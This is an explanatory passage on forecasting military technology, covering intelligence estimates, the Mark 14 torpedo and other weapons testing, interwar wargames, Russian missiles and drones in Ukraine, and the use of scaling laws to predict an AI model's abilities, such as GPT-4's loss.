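Michael Handel, a professor of naval strategy who wrote widely on intelligence failure, proposed a simpler rule in *Technological Surprise in War* (1987). The National Academies committee quotes his advice to "assume that the enemy knows as much as oneself". Handel argued that science works the same way everywhere, so if an important weapon is possible, more than one side will develop it. He drew this advice from Germany's abandoned work on chaff.

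Handel's rule would have helped with the Soviet atomic bomb, and it is a useful default when there is little evidence of a rival's work. The rule concerns what a rival knows, whereas the mirror-imaging that John and Stein warn against is mainly about what a rival wants. In 1969 the United States could have assumed that Soviet biologists were as capable as its own without assuming that Soviet leaders would also give up biological weapons.

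The rule is less useful for estimating performance. Two countries can know the same science without having the same materials, engines or factories, as the MiG-25 showed. A government that assumed its rivals were equally able in every field would also spend heavily on defences against weapons those rivals could not build. Handel thought it more prudent to accept that risk than to delay one's own research.

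Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2026, make several proposals that address errors in the cases above:

- **Rival's constraints.** Scientists and engineers should try to solve a problem with only the resources a rival has. A British team that had tried to design a rocket to reach London might have considered liquid fuel sooner.
- **A permanent dissenter.** Leaders should have someone whose job is to argue for preparing against events that seem unlikely.
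- **Accountability for inaction.** Reviews should ask why leaders did not act on a warning, as well as whether analysts gave one. Reviewers of Sputnik would then have had to examine the choice of Vanguard.

Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that the first of these exercises fails when participants playing the rival think as they themselves would, so the participants need to know the rival's culture well. They also recommend closer contact between officials and researchers, because the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers. They offer their framework as a starting point and give no evidence that organisations using it are surprised less often.

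### Why the record shows mostly failures

Intelligence failures become public when a satellite passes overhead or an unexpected bomb explodes, but successes may stay secret for decades. An agency that intercepts a rival's missile signals has to keep quiet about what it learns, because the rival can encrypt the signals if it finds out. A successful warning can also leave historians no surprise to study, if the government prepares a defence in time and the rival abandons the weapon.

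David reports that most American records on the early Soviet missile programme remain classified. Apart from U-2 photographs, the government has released very little about the technical sources, and almost nothing about cooperation with Britain. Outsiders therefore know more about the photographs than about the radio intercepts analysts used to decide where to look.

The common view of Sputnik began to change only in the 1970s, as officials released more of the records. In 2017 the CIA published 59 documents on the first three Sputniks and the Soviet missile programme, and more than half of the information was new. But agencies have reasons to release flattering records. Houghton was somewhat sceptical of the CIA's version and said that such documents are sometimes meant to protect the agency from blame. The warnings from 1955 to 1957 are hard to dismiss, because officials wrote them before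 the launch, but it is hard to know how many confident estimates from the same years were wrong and are still classified.

The cases historians can study therefore show how estimates go wrong, but not how often. A fairer test would use one rule to grade every estimate an agency made about one kind of weapon over a decade, including the routine ones. Graders would still have to decide how to score a claim that a rival "could" have a weapon by a certain year.

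## Testing weapons before they are used in war

A government can rarely test a rival's weapon before a war, but it can test its own as many times as it is willing to pay for. Tests still involve a forecast, because testers have to assume that the weapon will behave in war as it did on the range.

### From single parts to real crews

Testing usually begins with single parts and ends with soldiers or sailors using the whole weapon. In a component test, engineers check one part by itself, for example by dropping a torpedo's exploder onto a steel plate to see whether it goes off. In a developmental test, they check whether the assembled weapon meets its technical specification. The US Navy ran a developmental test in July 2026 for a coastal version of the Harpoon missile, which launched from land and engaged a target at sea, according to Defense Daily's *Harpoon Coastal Defense System Passes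 Navy Developmental Test* (2026).

In an operational test, a weapon's intended users try it under realistic conditions. The advocacy group POGO explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that these tests are meant to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat. A developmental test might show that a missile can hit a ship on a clear day, while an operational test might show that a tired crew takes too long to launch it, or that the missile cannot distinguish a warship from a fishing boat.

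Realistic tests use up ammunition, targets and crews' time. They also let more people see the weapon, so a navy that wants to keep a new device secret has a reason to test it less.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. Its secret Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a ship's hull, or when the exploder sensed the ship's magnetic field as the torpedo passed beneath the keel.

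On May 26, 1926, the Navy fired two live torpedoes, fitted with an early version of the magnetic exploder, at an old submarine. One blew it in two and the other passed underneath without exploding. WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* describes these as the only live American tests of a magnetic exploder before the war. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an official naval history, the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target in peacetime. Each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, and the Naval Undersea Museum adds that the Navy feared using up its small stock.

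The Navy used exercise torpedoes that carried an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. It counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the target ship. A torpedo could pass this test even if it ran much too deep or its exploder would never have worked.

Submarine crews discovered three major faults in combat:

| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | What confirmed it | Official action |
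|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about ten feet too deep | The depth recorder gave shallow readings, and real warheads were heavier than exercise heads | Shots into nets | Navy admitted the fault in August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all | Engineers had tested it only in northern magnetic latitudes | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages | Navy ordered it switched off in June 1943 |
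| Contact exploder often failed, especially on square hits | Nobody had fired a live production torpedo at a hull | Drop tests and shots at cliffs | Navy corrected it in September 1943 |

According to the Destroyer History Foundation, the depth error arose because the recorder sat just behind the torpedo's curved nose. The flow of water lowered the pressure there, so the recorder registered less depth than the torpedo had reached. The Navy needed 21 months of war to deal with all three faults, based on the correction dates from the naval reference site NavWeaps. Cox describes a fourth fault, a tendency to run in circles, which the Navy never completely fixed.

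The torpedo's faults made one another harder to detect. A torpedo that ran too deep never touched the hull, so its contact exploder was not triggered, and the captain seemed to have missed. When captains set their torpedoes to run shallower, they saw more premature explosions and more duds. Switching off the magnetic exploder stopped the premature explosions, which made the contact exploder's failures obvious.

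Overlapping faults also make each repair look less useful than it is. Suppose three independent faults each ruin half of all shots, so one shot in eight works. Repairing one fault raises this to one in four. A captain who still sees three failures in every four shots may conclude that the repair did nothing.

The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedoes, first blamed the captains and pointed to its successful peacetime tests. Some captains lost their commands. Others secretly switched off the magnetic exploder, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had fired so many torpedoes. Because they hid the change, any ship they sank would have counted as evidence that the magnetic exploder worked.

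Results in combat were also hard to measure. American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships, according to Defense Media Network's *Rear Adm. Charles Lockwood, the problems with the Mark 14*. Japanese records examined after the war showed only 109, or about one ship for every thirteen torpedoes. Misses have many causes, so a poor result did not show what was wrong. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood settled the question of how deep the torpedoes ran with a simple experiment that the Navy could have done in peacetime, but by then submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes, about a year's production.

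Aircrews suffered from a similar lack of testing. The Navy told them to drop their Mark 13 torpedoes at low height and speed to avoid damaging them, which made the aircraft easy targets. Tests after the Battle of Midway in 1942 showed that the torpedo's angle as it hit the water mattered more. The slow, low drops produced a flat angle that increased the damage. By 1944, crews could drop an improved Mark 13 from 800 feet at 260 knots.

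Japan tested its torpedoes extensively against real ships and spent more than a decade developing its long-range Type 93. An informant told the US Navy about it in 1940, but the Bureau of Ordnance overestimated its own torpedo and did not believe that Japan could have built a better one.

### How much a few trials prove

Even realistic tests reveal little about reliability if there are only a few of them. Suppose a weapon works with probability p on each shot, independently of the others. The chance that it works n times in a row is p^n. To find a 95 percent lower bound on its reliability after a perfect record, a tester looks for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

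p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a weapon succeeds in all ten of its trials, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74 percent. A weapon that fails on 26 percent of its shots has about one chance in twenty of passing all ten trials. With one failure in ten trials, the lower bound drops to 61 percent.

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower bound on reliability | Cost at $160,000 a shot |
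|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | $0.3 million |
| 10 | 74% | $1.6 million |
| 29 | 90% | $4.6 million |
| 59 | 95% | $9.4 million |
| 299 | 99% | $48 million |

The two shots of 1926 produced one success and one failure. The same 5 percent rule, applied at both ends, puts the exploder's reliability anywhere from about 3 to 97 percent, so the Navy had learned almost nothing about how often it would work. Fifty-nine live shots would have used up about 7 percent of a year's production at the 1942 rate, and the Navy would also have needed targets.

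The formula assumes that test conditions match those of war. Three hundred successful shots in northern waters would not have shown how the magnetic exploder behaved near the equator. More trials reduce random error, but testers also have to vary the conditions to find faults that appear only under certain conditions. Testing parts separately can save money, since dropping an exploder on a steel plate costs much less than firing a whole torpedo, but it cannot show how the parts affect each other.

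### When promises went beyond the tests

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes several American programmes that delivered less than promised. One was Nike-X, a planned system of nuclear-armed interceptors to defend against Soviet missiles. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved". The government turned the project into a thin national defence against China in 1967, and then into Safeguard, a defence of American missile silos, in 1969. Safeguard's only site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, opened in 1975. The government closed it within months because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack.

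Resor may still have been right about the engineering, despite the closure. He was talking about whether the system would meet its design objectives, and the government then changed the system's purpose twice. But meeting those objectives would not have shown that the system could defeat hundreds of real warheads. Nobody could test that realistically, particularly after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

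The Navy tested a rail gun that used magnetic fields instead of explosives to fire projectiles. Its supporters expected it to reach targets more than 200 nautical miles away, and test shots flew at more than five times the speed of sound. But the heat wore out the barrels quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships had too little electrical power to spare. The Navy cancelled the project in 2021 after spending about fifteen years and $500 million on it.

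A fast test shot was weak evidence that the rail gun would be useful, because a warship needs a gun that can keep firing. Still, the Navy found the rail gun's problems before any crew depended on it, which it failed to do with the Mark 14 torpedo.

Military planners can also rely on a weapon's promised performance before any test has confirmed it. Crane (2026), a military historian, recalls an Army wargame in the early 2000s in which Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles, drones and sensors, saved American forces from disaster. The organisers assumed the equipment would do everything its developers claimed. The Army was already changing its organisation and tactics to suit the system, which it cancelled in 2009 after spending at least $19 billion, according to Lin.

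### Lin's explanation of optimism

Lin argues that psychology, military culture and organisational interests all encourage people to expect too much from new weapons. The psychological causes include planners' tendency to concentrate on the best case and ignore delays in similar projects. Planners also judge a weapon by the evidence in front of them, such as a successful demonstration without decoys. They demand more evidence for claims they dislike, asking whether they must believe them rather than whether they can.

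The main cultural cause is the American military's "can-do" attitude, which helps soldiers persevere but can make technical doubts sound defeatist. Lin's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s programme to protect the whole United States from nuclear missiles. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that the country would solve any problems because the goal was so desirable. Lin adds that Americans remember radar and the atomic bomb as having won the Second World War, so they more readily expect later inventions to win wars too.

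Managers of weapons programmes have a reason to sound optimistic whatever they think, because the armed services compete for money and a manager who is frank about a programme's problems may lose its budget to a rival. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a manager is deliberately exaggerating or believes the forecast. Better training might help a manager who is mistaken, but it would do little to stop one from exaggerating to protect a budget.

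Lin picked his programmes as examples, so they cannot show how common excessive optimism is. But his account fits the Bureau of Ordnance well. The Bureau credited successful tests to the torpedo and blamed failures in combat on the crews, which is one of the biases Lin lists.

Lin proposes that the government assess new technologies more realistically, with technically trained managers, independent reviews, and funding that depends on proven progress, for example on the readiness scale. He also proposes letting military units experiment with small numbers of cheap weapons and adapt them to local needs, as American soldiers in Vietnam did when they added armour and machine guns to trucks. He estimates that such local work receives less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's $384 billion budget for research and procurement, and he accepts that it would not suit warships.

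### The Pentagon's testing office

The US Department of Defense has an office that independently reviews weapons tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The armed services run their own tests. The office oversees these tests and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so it can challenge a service that rates its own weapon too highly.

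On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and ended its contractor support. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant work for slowing the delivery of weapons and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

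The office had 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, according to totals calculated from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapon programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or been cancelled or merged, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The drop therefore overstates how much oversight the cuts removed.

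Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, including some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months. According to Military Times, GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. A year without a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, though, because the Mark 14's faults stayed hidden until the war.

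By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the cuts. The removal makes it harder for outside analysts to check the claims of contractors and the armed services. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

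### Whether testing takes too long

Hegseth argues that soldiers cannot use a good weapon while it is waiting for another test. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* agreed that the cuts to testing could speed up delivery, but warned about the loss of independent oversight. Early demands for proof can also count against a technology that later succeeds. Lin recalls that in 1977 GAO criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its military users had not formally established a need for it. American forces now rely on GPS so heavily that they worry about their dependence on it.

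The best amount of testing depends partly on how quickly users would find and fix a fault without it. Suppose that three months of testing during a war would reveal any serious fault, and that users would otherwise need 21 months to find and correct it, as with the Mark 14. If a faulty weapon is useless and the repair itself takes little time, testing always delays the weapon by three months, but it avoids 21 months with a useless weapon if there is a fault. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault exceeds 3/21, or about 14 percent. If users could find and correct the fault in one month, as they might with a cheap drone, the three-month test would never be worth the delay. This calculation leaves out the people who might die while users discover the fault.

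Delaying a weapon to test it usually does less harm in peacetime, and the Navy had fifteen years after the 1926 shots to test its magnetic exploder. Testing can also speed up development if it starts early enough to catch faults while they are easy to fix. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and it recommended that the Pentagon do this more. However, companies do not have to test their products against an enemy, so weapons programs may not be able to fully match their schedules.

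In his memorandum, Hegseth does not name a weapon that the testing office delayed or say how long any delay lasted. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts, according to the letter from Warren's office.

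## Predicting effects in war, and what first use showed

A weapon can pass every test and still change a war much less, or much more, than its performance suggests. The enemy will respond to it, and its users may not have enough of it or yet know how best to fight with it.

Firing more missiles at once can get a larger share of them past a defence, even if neither side's weapons change. Suppose an air-defence battery has 16 interceptors ready, and each has a 50 percent chance of destroying a missile. Against eight missiles, the crew can fire two interceptors at each, which gives a 75 percent chance of destroying it, so the battery should stop six. Against 24 missiles arriving together, the crew can do no better than fire one interceptor at each of 16, which should stop eight. The share that gets through rises from 25 to 67 percent.

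Doctrine, an army's settled way of fighting, can lag years behind its equipment. Tracy notes that after machine guns strengthened the defence in the First World War, armies on the Western Front needed several years to develop tactics for attacking successfully again. Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer point out in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* that an army's doctrine and training depend on the equipment it already owns, which may slow the change. The enemy's response is usually even harder to forecast.

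### Wargames and the Pacific war

Planners mainly use wargames to explore these questions. The players on each side give orders with limited knowledge of the other's moves. Umpires apply rules to work out the losses, and the players decide what to do with their remaining forces. Exercises are similar but use real ships, aircraft and crews. They can show delays and breakdowns that a rulebook leaves out, but they cost more, so planners can try fewer variations. A wargame or exercise shows one way a war could go, but not how likely it is.

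The best-known war games took place at the US Naval War College between the world wars. Norman Friedman, who wrote a history of them under a government contract, describes them in an essay for the Hoover Institution. Each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the Navy's plan for a war with Japan. Both sides had many aircraft, so officers who were not aviators learned what aircraft could do. William Halsey arrived as a destroyer specialist, left wanting to train in aviation, and later became a successful carrier commander.

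The Navy also used the college as a laboratory. Comments on the 1933 Big Game led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the plan for a Pacific war, and Friedman writes that the Navy carried out the revised plan in 1943–45. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interwar naval experimentation offers lessons today* credits exercises and planning, as well as games, with helping to turn a fleet that expected one decisive battle into one that expected a long advance across the ocean.

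Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the Naval War College in 1960 that nothing in the war had been a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", as quoted in Sea History (2020). The magazine adds that he was playing to his audience. The Hoover Institution's *Strategika discussion questions 104* lists Japanese skill at night fighting as something else the college's war games largely missed.

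The kamikaze attacks used ordinary aircraft in a way the players had not imagined. The players may have failed to foresee Japan's skill at night fighting for a different reason. The games' rules drew on the Navy's latest estimates of each side's capabilities, according to another Hoover Institution essay, so any error in those estimates would have carried over into the games. More games would not have corrected a mistake such as the Bureau of Ordnance's low opinion of Japanese torpedoes.

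Nimitz also said that officers had fought the war in the game rooms in many different ways. If players try enough variations, one will probably resemble whatever happens, just as reviewers of an intelligence failure nearly always find a warning. A more informative test is whether a game led to a decision that proved right, as the 1933 game apparently did.

CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* reports that the Japanese navy's wargames became deterministic between the wars, and that officers used insights from them as evidence. The Newport faculty, by contrast, encouraged students to question the rules and assumptions. That is a safer way to use a game, because a player who finds a bad assumption learns something even if the game's outcome is wrong.

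### Four Russian weapons in Ukraine

Tracy studied four long-range weapons that Russia first used in its war against Ukraine. For each one, he compared what officials, analysts and scholars expected with how the weapon performed and what they said about it afterwards.

| Weapon | Expectation | First use | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | Impossible to intercept | March 2022 | Ukraine succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept it |
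| Tsirkon, a cruise missile | Harder to stop than the Kinzhal | February 2024 | Ukraine intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik, a medium- or intermediate-range ballistic missile | No settled expectation | November 2024 | Limited damage |
| UMPK, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a glide bomb | Dangerous but crude | Early 2023 | Very hard to counter |

Russia described the Kinzhal as hypersonic, which in weapons jargon means that a missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and uses lift to stay up and manoeuvre. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told the Senate, "There is no defense against hypersonic." In May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kinzhal with the American Patriot system, and twelve days later Ukraine stopped six more. The interceptors were of a type first deployed in the late 1990s.

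Some analysts then decided that the Kinzhal had never been a true hypersonic weapon and moved their expectations to the Tsirkon. Ukraine reportedly intercepted that too. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman explained that the Tsirkon slows as it dives through the dense lower air. An analyst could have estimated this weakness before first use, because drag is ordinary physics.

The Oreshnik belongs to a class of missile that a 1987 treaty had banned the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying, and few people expected Russia to use one. Ukrainian officials at first took it for an intercontinental missile. The strike, on a factory in Dnipro, did little damage, and Western officials soon said the missile would not change the war. However, Tracy cites a Reuters report that its warheads carried no explosives, so the damage was weak evidence of what an armed Oreshnik could do.

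Analysts initially saw the UMPK as a sign that Russia was running out of better weapons. The kit adds wings and satellite guidance to bombs Russia already had, and lets an aircraft release them about 70 kilometres from the target. The bomb is small and has no engine, so it gives off little heat and is hard to see on radar. It is also cheap enough to use in large numbers, and Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025. None of these features was new, but analysts had underestimated their combined effect against an enemy with too few ways to reach the aircraft.

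### How the interception rates changed

The early interception rates did not last. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had modified the Kinzhal and the related Iskander-M missile. *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (The Moscow Times, 2025) says the missiles now veered off their predictable path near the target. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September, according to Kyiv Post, which cites the Financial Times report.

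Later figures are lower than those Tracy gave. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's air defense missile deliveries drop by two-thirds* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped none of 24 ballistic missiles and none of four Tsirkons on August 5, 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* reports that Ukraine intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8 percent, in September, October and most of November 2026. That estimate comes from outside researchers and combines several types of missile. It also counts every missile launched, whereas the earlier Kinzhal figure counted only those Ukraine tried to intercept.

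There are at least three possible causes, and the evidence for each comes from a different time:

- **Better missiles.** In September 2025 the rate fell although Russia launched fewer missiles than in August, so larger salvos do not explain the drop. RUSI's *Iskander*, from a British defence institute, says the causes are unclear, although several reports mention new software.
- **Better tactics.** A senior Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that a shortage of interceptors had not decided the result on August 5, 2026. Russia had scouted the defences with drones all day, then fired many missiles at once from several directions.
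- **Too few interceptors.** President Zelensky said in late 2026 that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month. That is about 33 in the 83 days that the estimate covers. If Ukraine had no others left, it could have stopped at most a tenth of the 331 missiles even if every shot had hit.

The 8 percent is therefore weak evidence of how good the missiles are. A well-supplied country might stop many more of them. An analyst who assumed that the results of 2023 and 2024 would hold would have been wrong about 2026.

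### Whether use makes weapons seem normal

Tracy argues that first use usually makes a weapon seem normal. People stop calling it revolutionary or obsolete and start comparing it with familiar weapons. He concludes that analysts should first ask how a new weapon would fit into the way armies already fight.

His category of "normal" is broad enough to include both the Oreshnik, which had done little damage, and the UMPK, which commentators called Russia's most effective aerial weapon against Ukrainian troops. If both count as normal, he is mainly claiming that people tend to stop using extreme language, which does not help a planner who needs to know how many soldiers a weapon will kill.

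His evidence also consists largely of statements by Russia's adversaries, who had reasons to sound calm. In March 2022, more than a year before anyone intercepted a Kinzhal, American officials said the missile was no "game changer". They had some grounds, since Russia was firing it at targets that older missiles could have hit. But a NATO spokesperson who says a new missile will not deter the alliance is both assessing the weapon and sending Russia a message.

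All four cases involve one country's weapons in one war, and some of the alarm has since returned. A former Ukrainian official told the Financial Times in 2025 that the modified missiles were "a game changer for Russia", according to Kyiv Post. Russia used the Oreshnik again in January 2026, near the Polish border. Gak, Tarasova-Markina and colleagues (2026) report in *Russia strikes western Ukraine with Oreshnik ballistic missile* that the British, French and German leaders called this escalatory and unacceptable. The leaders were responding more to the threat to Europe than to the damage, so a weapon can seem militarily ordinary and still frighten governments. Russia used the missile a third time in May, at Bila Tserkva near Kyiv, according to the Financial Express' *Russia uses nuclear-capable Oreshnik in one of the war's biggest attacks*. It had not used it again by September 11, when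 Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* that a Russian lawmaker had threatened a fourth strike.

Tracy accepts that nuclear weapons are an exception, since their use made them seem more exceptional. A rule that holds for most weapons can still fail for the most important one, so a forecaster needs a way to recognise an exception in advance. One sign is a very large jump in performance that physical theory supports, as with the atomic bomb. The Kinzhal, by contrast, was hard to intercept but carried much the same warhead as other missiles.

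### Gas and tanks in the First World War

Poison gas is Tracy's main historical example. Before its large-scale use in the First World War, people imagined there would be no defence against it. Soldiers soon found that masks helped, and that even rags soaked in urine gave some protection. By the end of the war, many combatants thought gas was no worse a threat than high explosive. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American, British and French representatives who were familiar with gas said it resembled older ways of fighting.

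But the same conference produced a treaty banning gas in war, though it never came into force, so governments were still treating gas as a special case, whatever their experts said. Regens and colleagues point out that the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart was still overestimating the future importance of gas in 1925. Tracy himself notes that gas came to seem strange again after long periods without use, so people can forget some of what they learn from first use.

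The first use of tanks, by contrast, made them look weaker than they would become. Britain first sent them into battle on the Somme in September 1916. It had only 49, and many broke down or got stuck. At Cambrai in November 1917 it used more than 400 on firmer ground and broke through strong German defences in a day, although German counter-attacks soon recovered much of the land. The later tanks had better armour, but their numbers, the ground and the tactics probably mattered more, so an observer who accurately measured a tank's speed and armour on the Somme could still have failed to predict the breakthrough at Cambrai.

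Regens and colleagues distinguish technologies that transform war from those that only disrupt it for a time. They conclude that most new weapons since 1914 have been disruptive, based on a short survey rather than a count of cases. They also think that tanks, aircraft, submarines and better communications had together transformed war by 1918, and that few commanders saw it. A combination of weapons can therefore change how armies fight even if each weapon seems ordinary. Anyone who checks Tracy's claim one weapon at a time could miss such a change.

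### The dispute over drones

Drones are the main current test of the idea that new weapons rarely transform war. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued that drones are part of an old contest between avoiding detection in the air and detecting aircraft. They examined fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming and needed support from other forces. Tracy cites their study to support his own claim.

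The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues instead, in *Battles of Precise Mass*, a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs, that cheap drones are remaking war by letting armies combine accuracy with large numbers, which once seemed to be alternatives. The three wars that Calcara and colleagues studied came before the mass use of very small, cheap drones in Ukraine, so the disagreement is partly about different weapons. Tracy left small drones out of his study because they carry little explosive, but he mentions them as an effective technology that analysts failed to anticipate.

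The attack in which Russia used its third Oreshnik offers evidence for both sides of the debate over how much drones matter. Ukraine said that it shot down or jammed 549 of 600 attack drones, or about 92 percent, the Financial Express reports, as Calcara and colleagues would expect of a well-organised defence. But about fifty drones got through, and drones can be useful even when they never reach a target. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) explains that Russia mixes them with missiles and decoys, so defenders have to track many threats at once and ration their interceptors. On August 5, 2026, drones scouted for the missiles that Ukraine failed to stop. A high interception rate therefore does not show that drones have little effect, and counting only the targets they hit would understate their effect.

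The two sides also differ on what counts as a revolution. Calcara and colleagues ask whether drones have overturned the contest between attack and defence. Even if they have not, an army might still have to change how it moves, hides and supplies its soldiers. Separate forecasts of those changes would be more useful for planning, for example a forecast of how far behind the front a truck can safely drive in daylight.

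### Preparing to recover from surprise

Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, argues in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies cannot rely on predicting the next battlefield and should prepare to recover quickly when they are wrong. He recommends doctrine that leaves room for dissent, a mix of forces, commanders who can improvise, and a fast way to spread lessons between units. One of his cases is the October 1973 war, in which Egyptian infantry with guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks in the first days. Israeli crews learned to watch for launches, fire at the missile operators and keep moving, and their losses to the missiles fell.

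Finkel's approach suits surprises that soldiers can overcome with new tactics and the equipment they already have. It also fits gas, since troops could improvise some protection within days. But preparing to recover also involves forecasting, because an army has to decide which spare forces to keep and estimate how much time it will have to adapt.

Recovery takes much longer when it depends on factories. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025 and is working towards a capacity of 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, according to the Associated Press. Officials and experts told the news agency that starting production in Ukraine would take years, even with a licence. A Ukrainian company is developing its own interceptor but does not expect it to stop a ballistic missile before 2027.

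Planners therefore still need forecasts for anything that takes years to build, but these forecasts can be fairly rough. Before 2022, nobody knew how often a Patriot would hit a Kinzhal. A planner could still have guessed a low and a high hit rate, compared the missiles Russia might fire with the interceptors available, and found that the defence would run short of interceptors either way.

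## Predicting an AI model's abilities before it is trained

A single training run for a leading AI model costs about $500 million in computing power alone, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts. Developers would therefore like to know what a model will be able to do before they train it. Physics made such a prediction possible for the atomic bomb, but no comparable theory exists for AI models. Developers can instead train much smaller models and extend the trend in their results, which they measure against the amount of computation rather than the year. Such forecasts have worked well for a model's prediction error and less well for its ability to do particular tasks.

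### How a language model learns

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which the developer trains further in post-training, for example on good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training that rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify.

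The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token it is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 100 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent, and 2.30 at 10 percent. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen. The average cannot reach zero because nobody can predict every word. Many names could follow "the winner was", for example.

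### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law relates the loss L to the computation C used in training:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove. A sets the size of the rest, and α determines how fast it shrinks. A forecast takes four steps:

1. The developer trains several small models in the same way, with different amounts of computation.
2. The developer measures each model's loss on the same unseen text.
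3. A computer finds the values of E, A and α that fit these losses best.
4. The developer puts the computation planned for the large model into the formula.

Suppose small models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation have losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. These losses fit an E of 1.5 and an A of 2.0, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts the part of the loss above E by 20 percent (an α of about 0.097). A model trained with 10,000 times as much computation as the largest of the three has a predicted loss of 1.5 + 1.28 × 0.8^4, or about 2.02.

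However, a curve with E set to zero also passes within 0.015 of all three points, and it predicts a loss of 1.75. Two formulas can therefore both fit the results from small models but differ widely in their predictions for the planned model. To tell such formulas apart, developers need precise measurements over a wide range of sizes.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

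OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

This time the small models used at most 1/1,000 as much computation as GPT-4. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group.

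OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, which makes them better evidence than a hindcast. But OpenAI graded its own forecasts and kept the model's size and training computation secret, so outsiders could not repeat the work. The method also worked only for problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, so it could not cover problems that only the large model could solve, which are the ones most likely to involve a capability jump.

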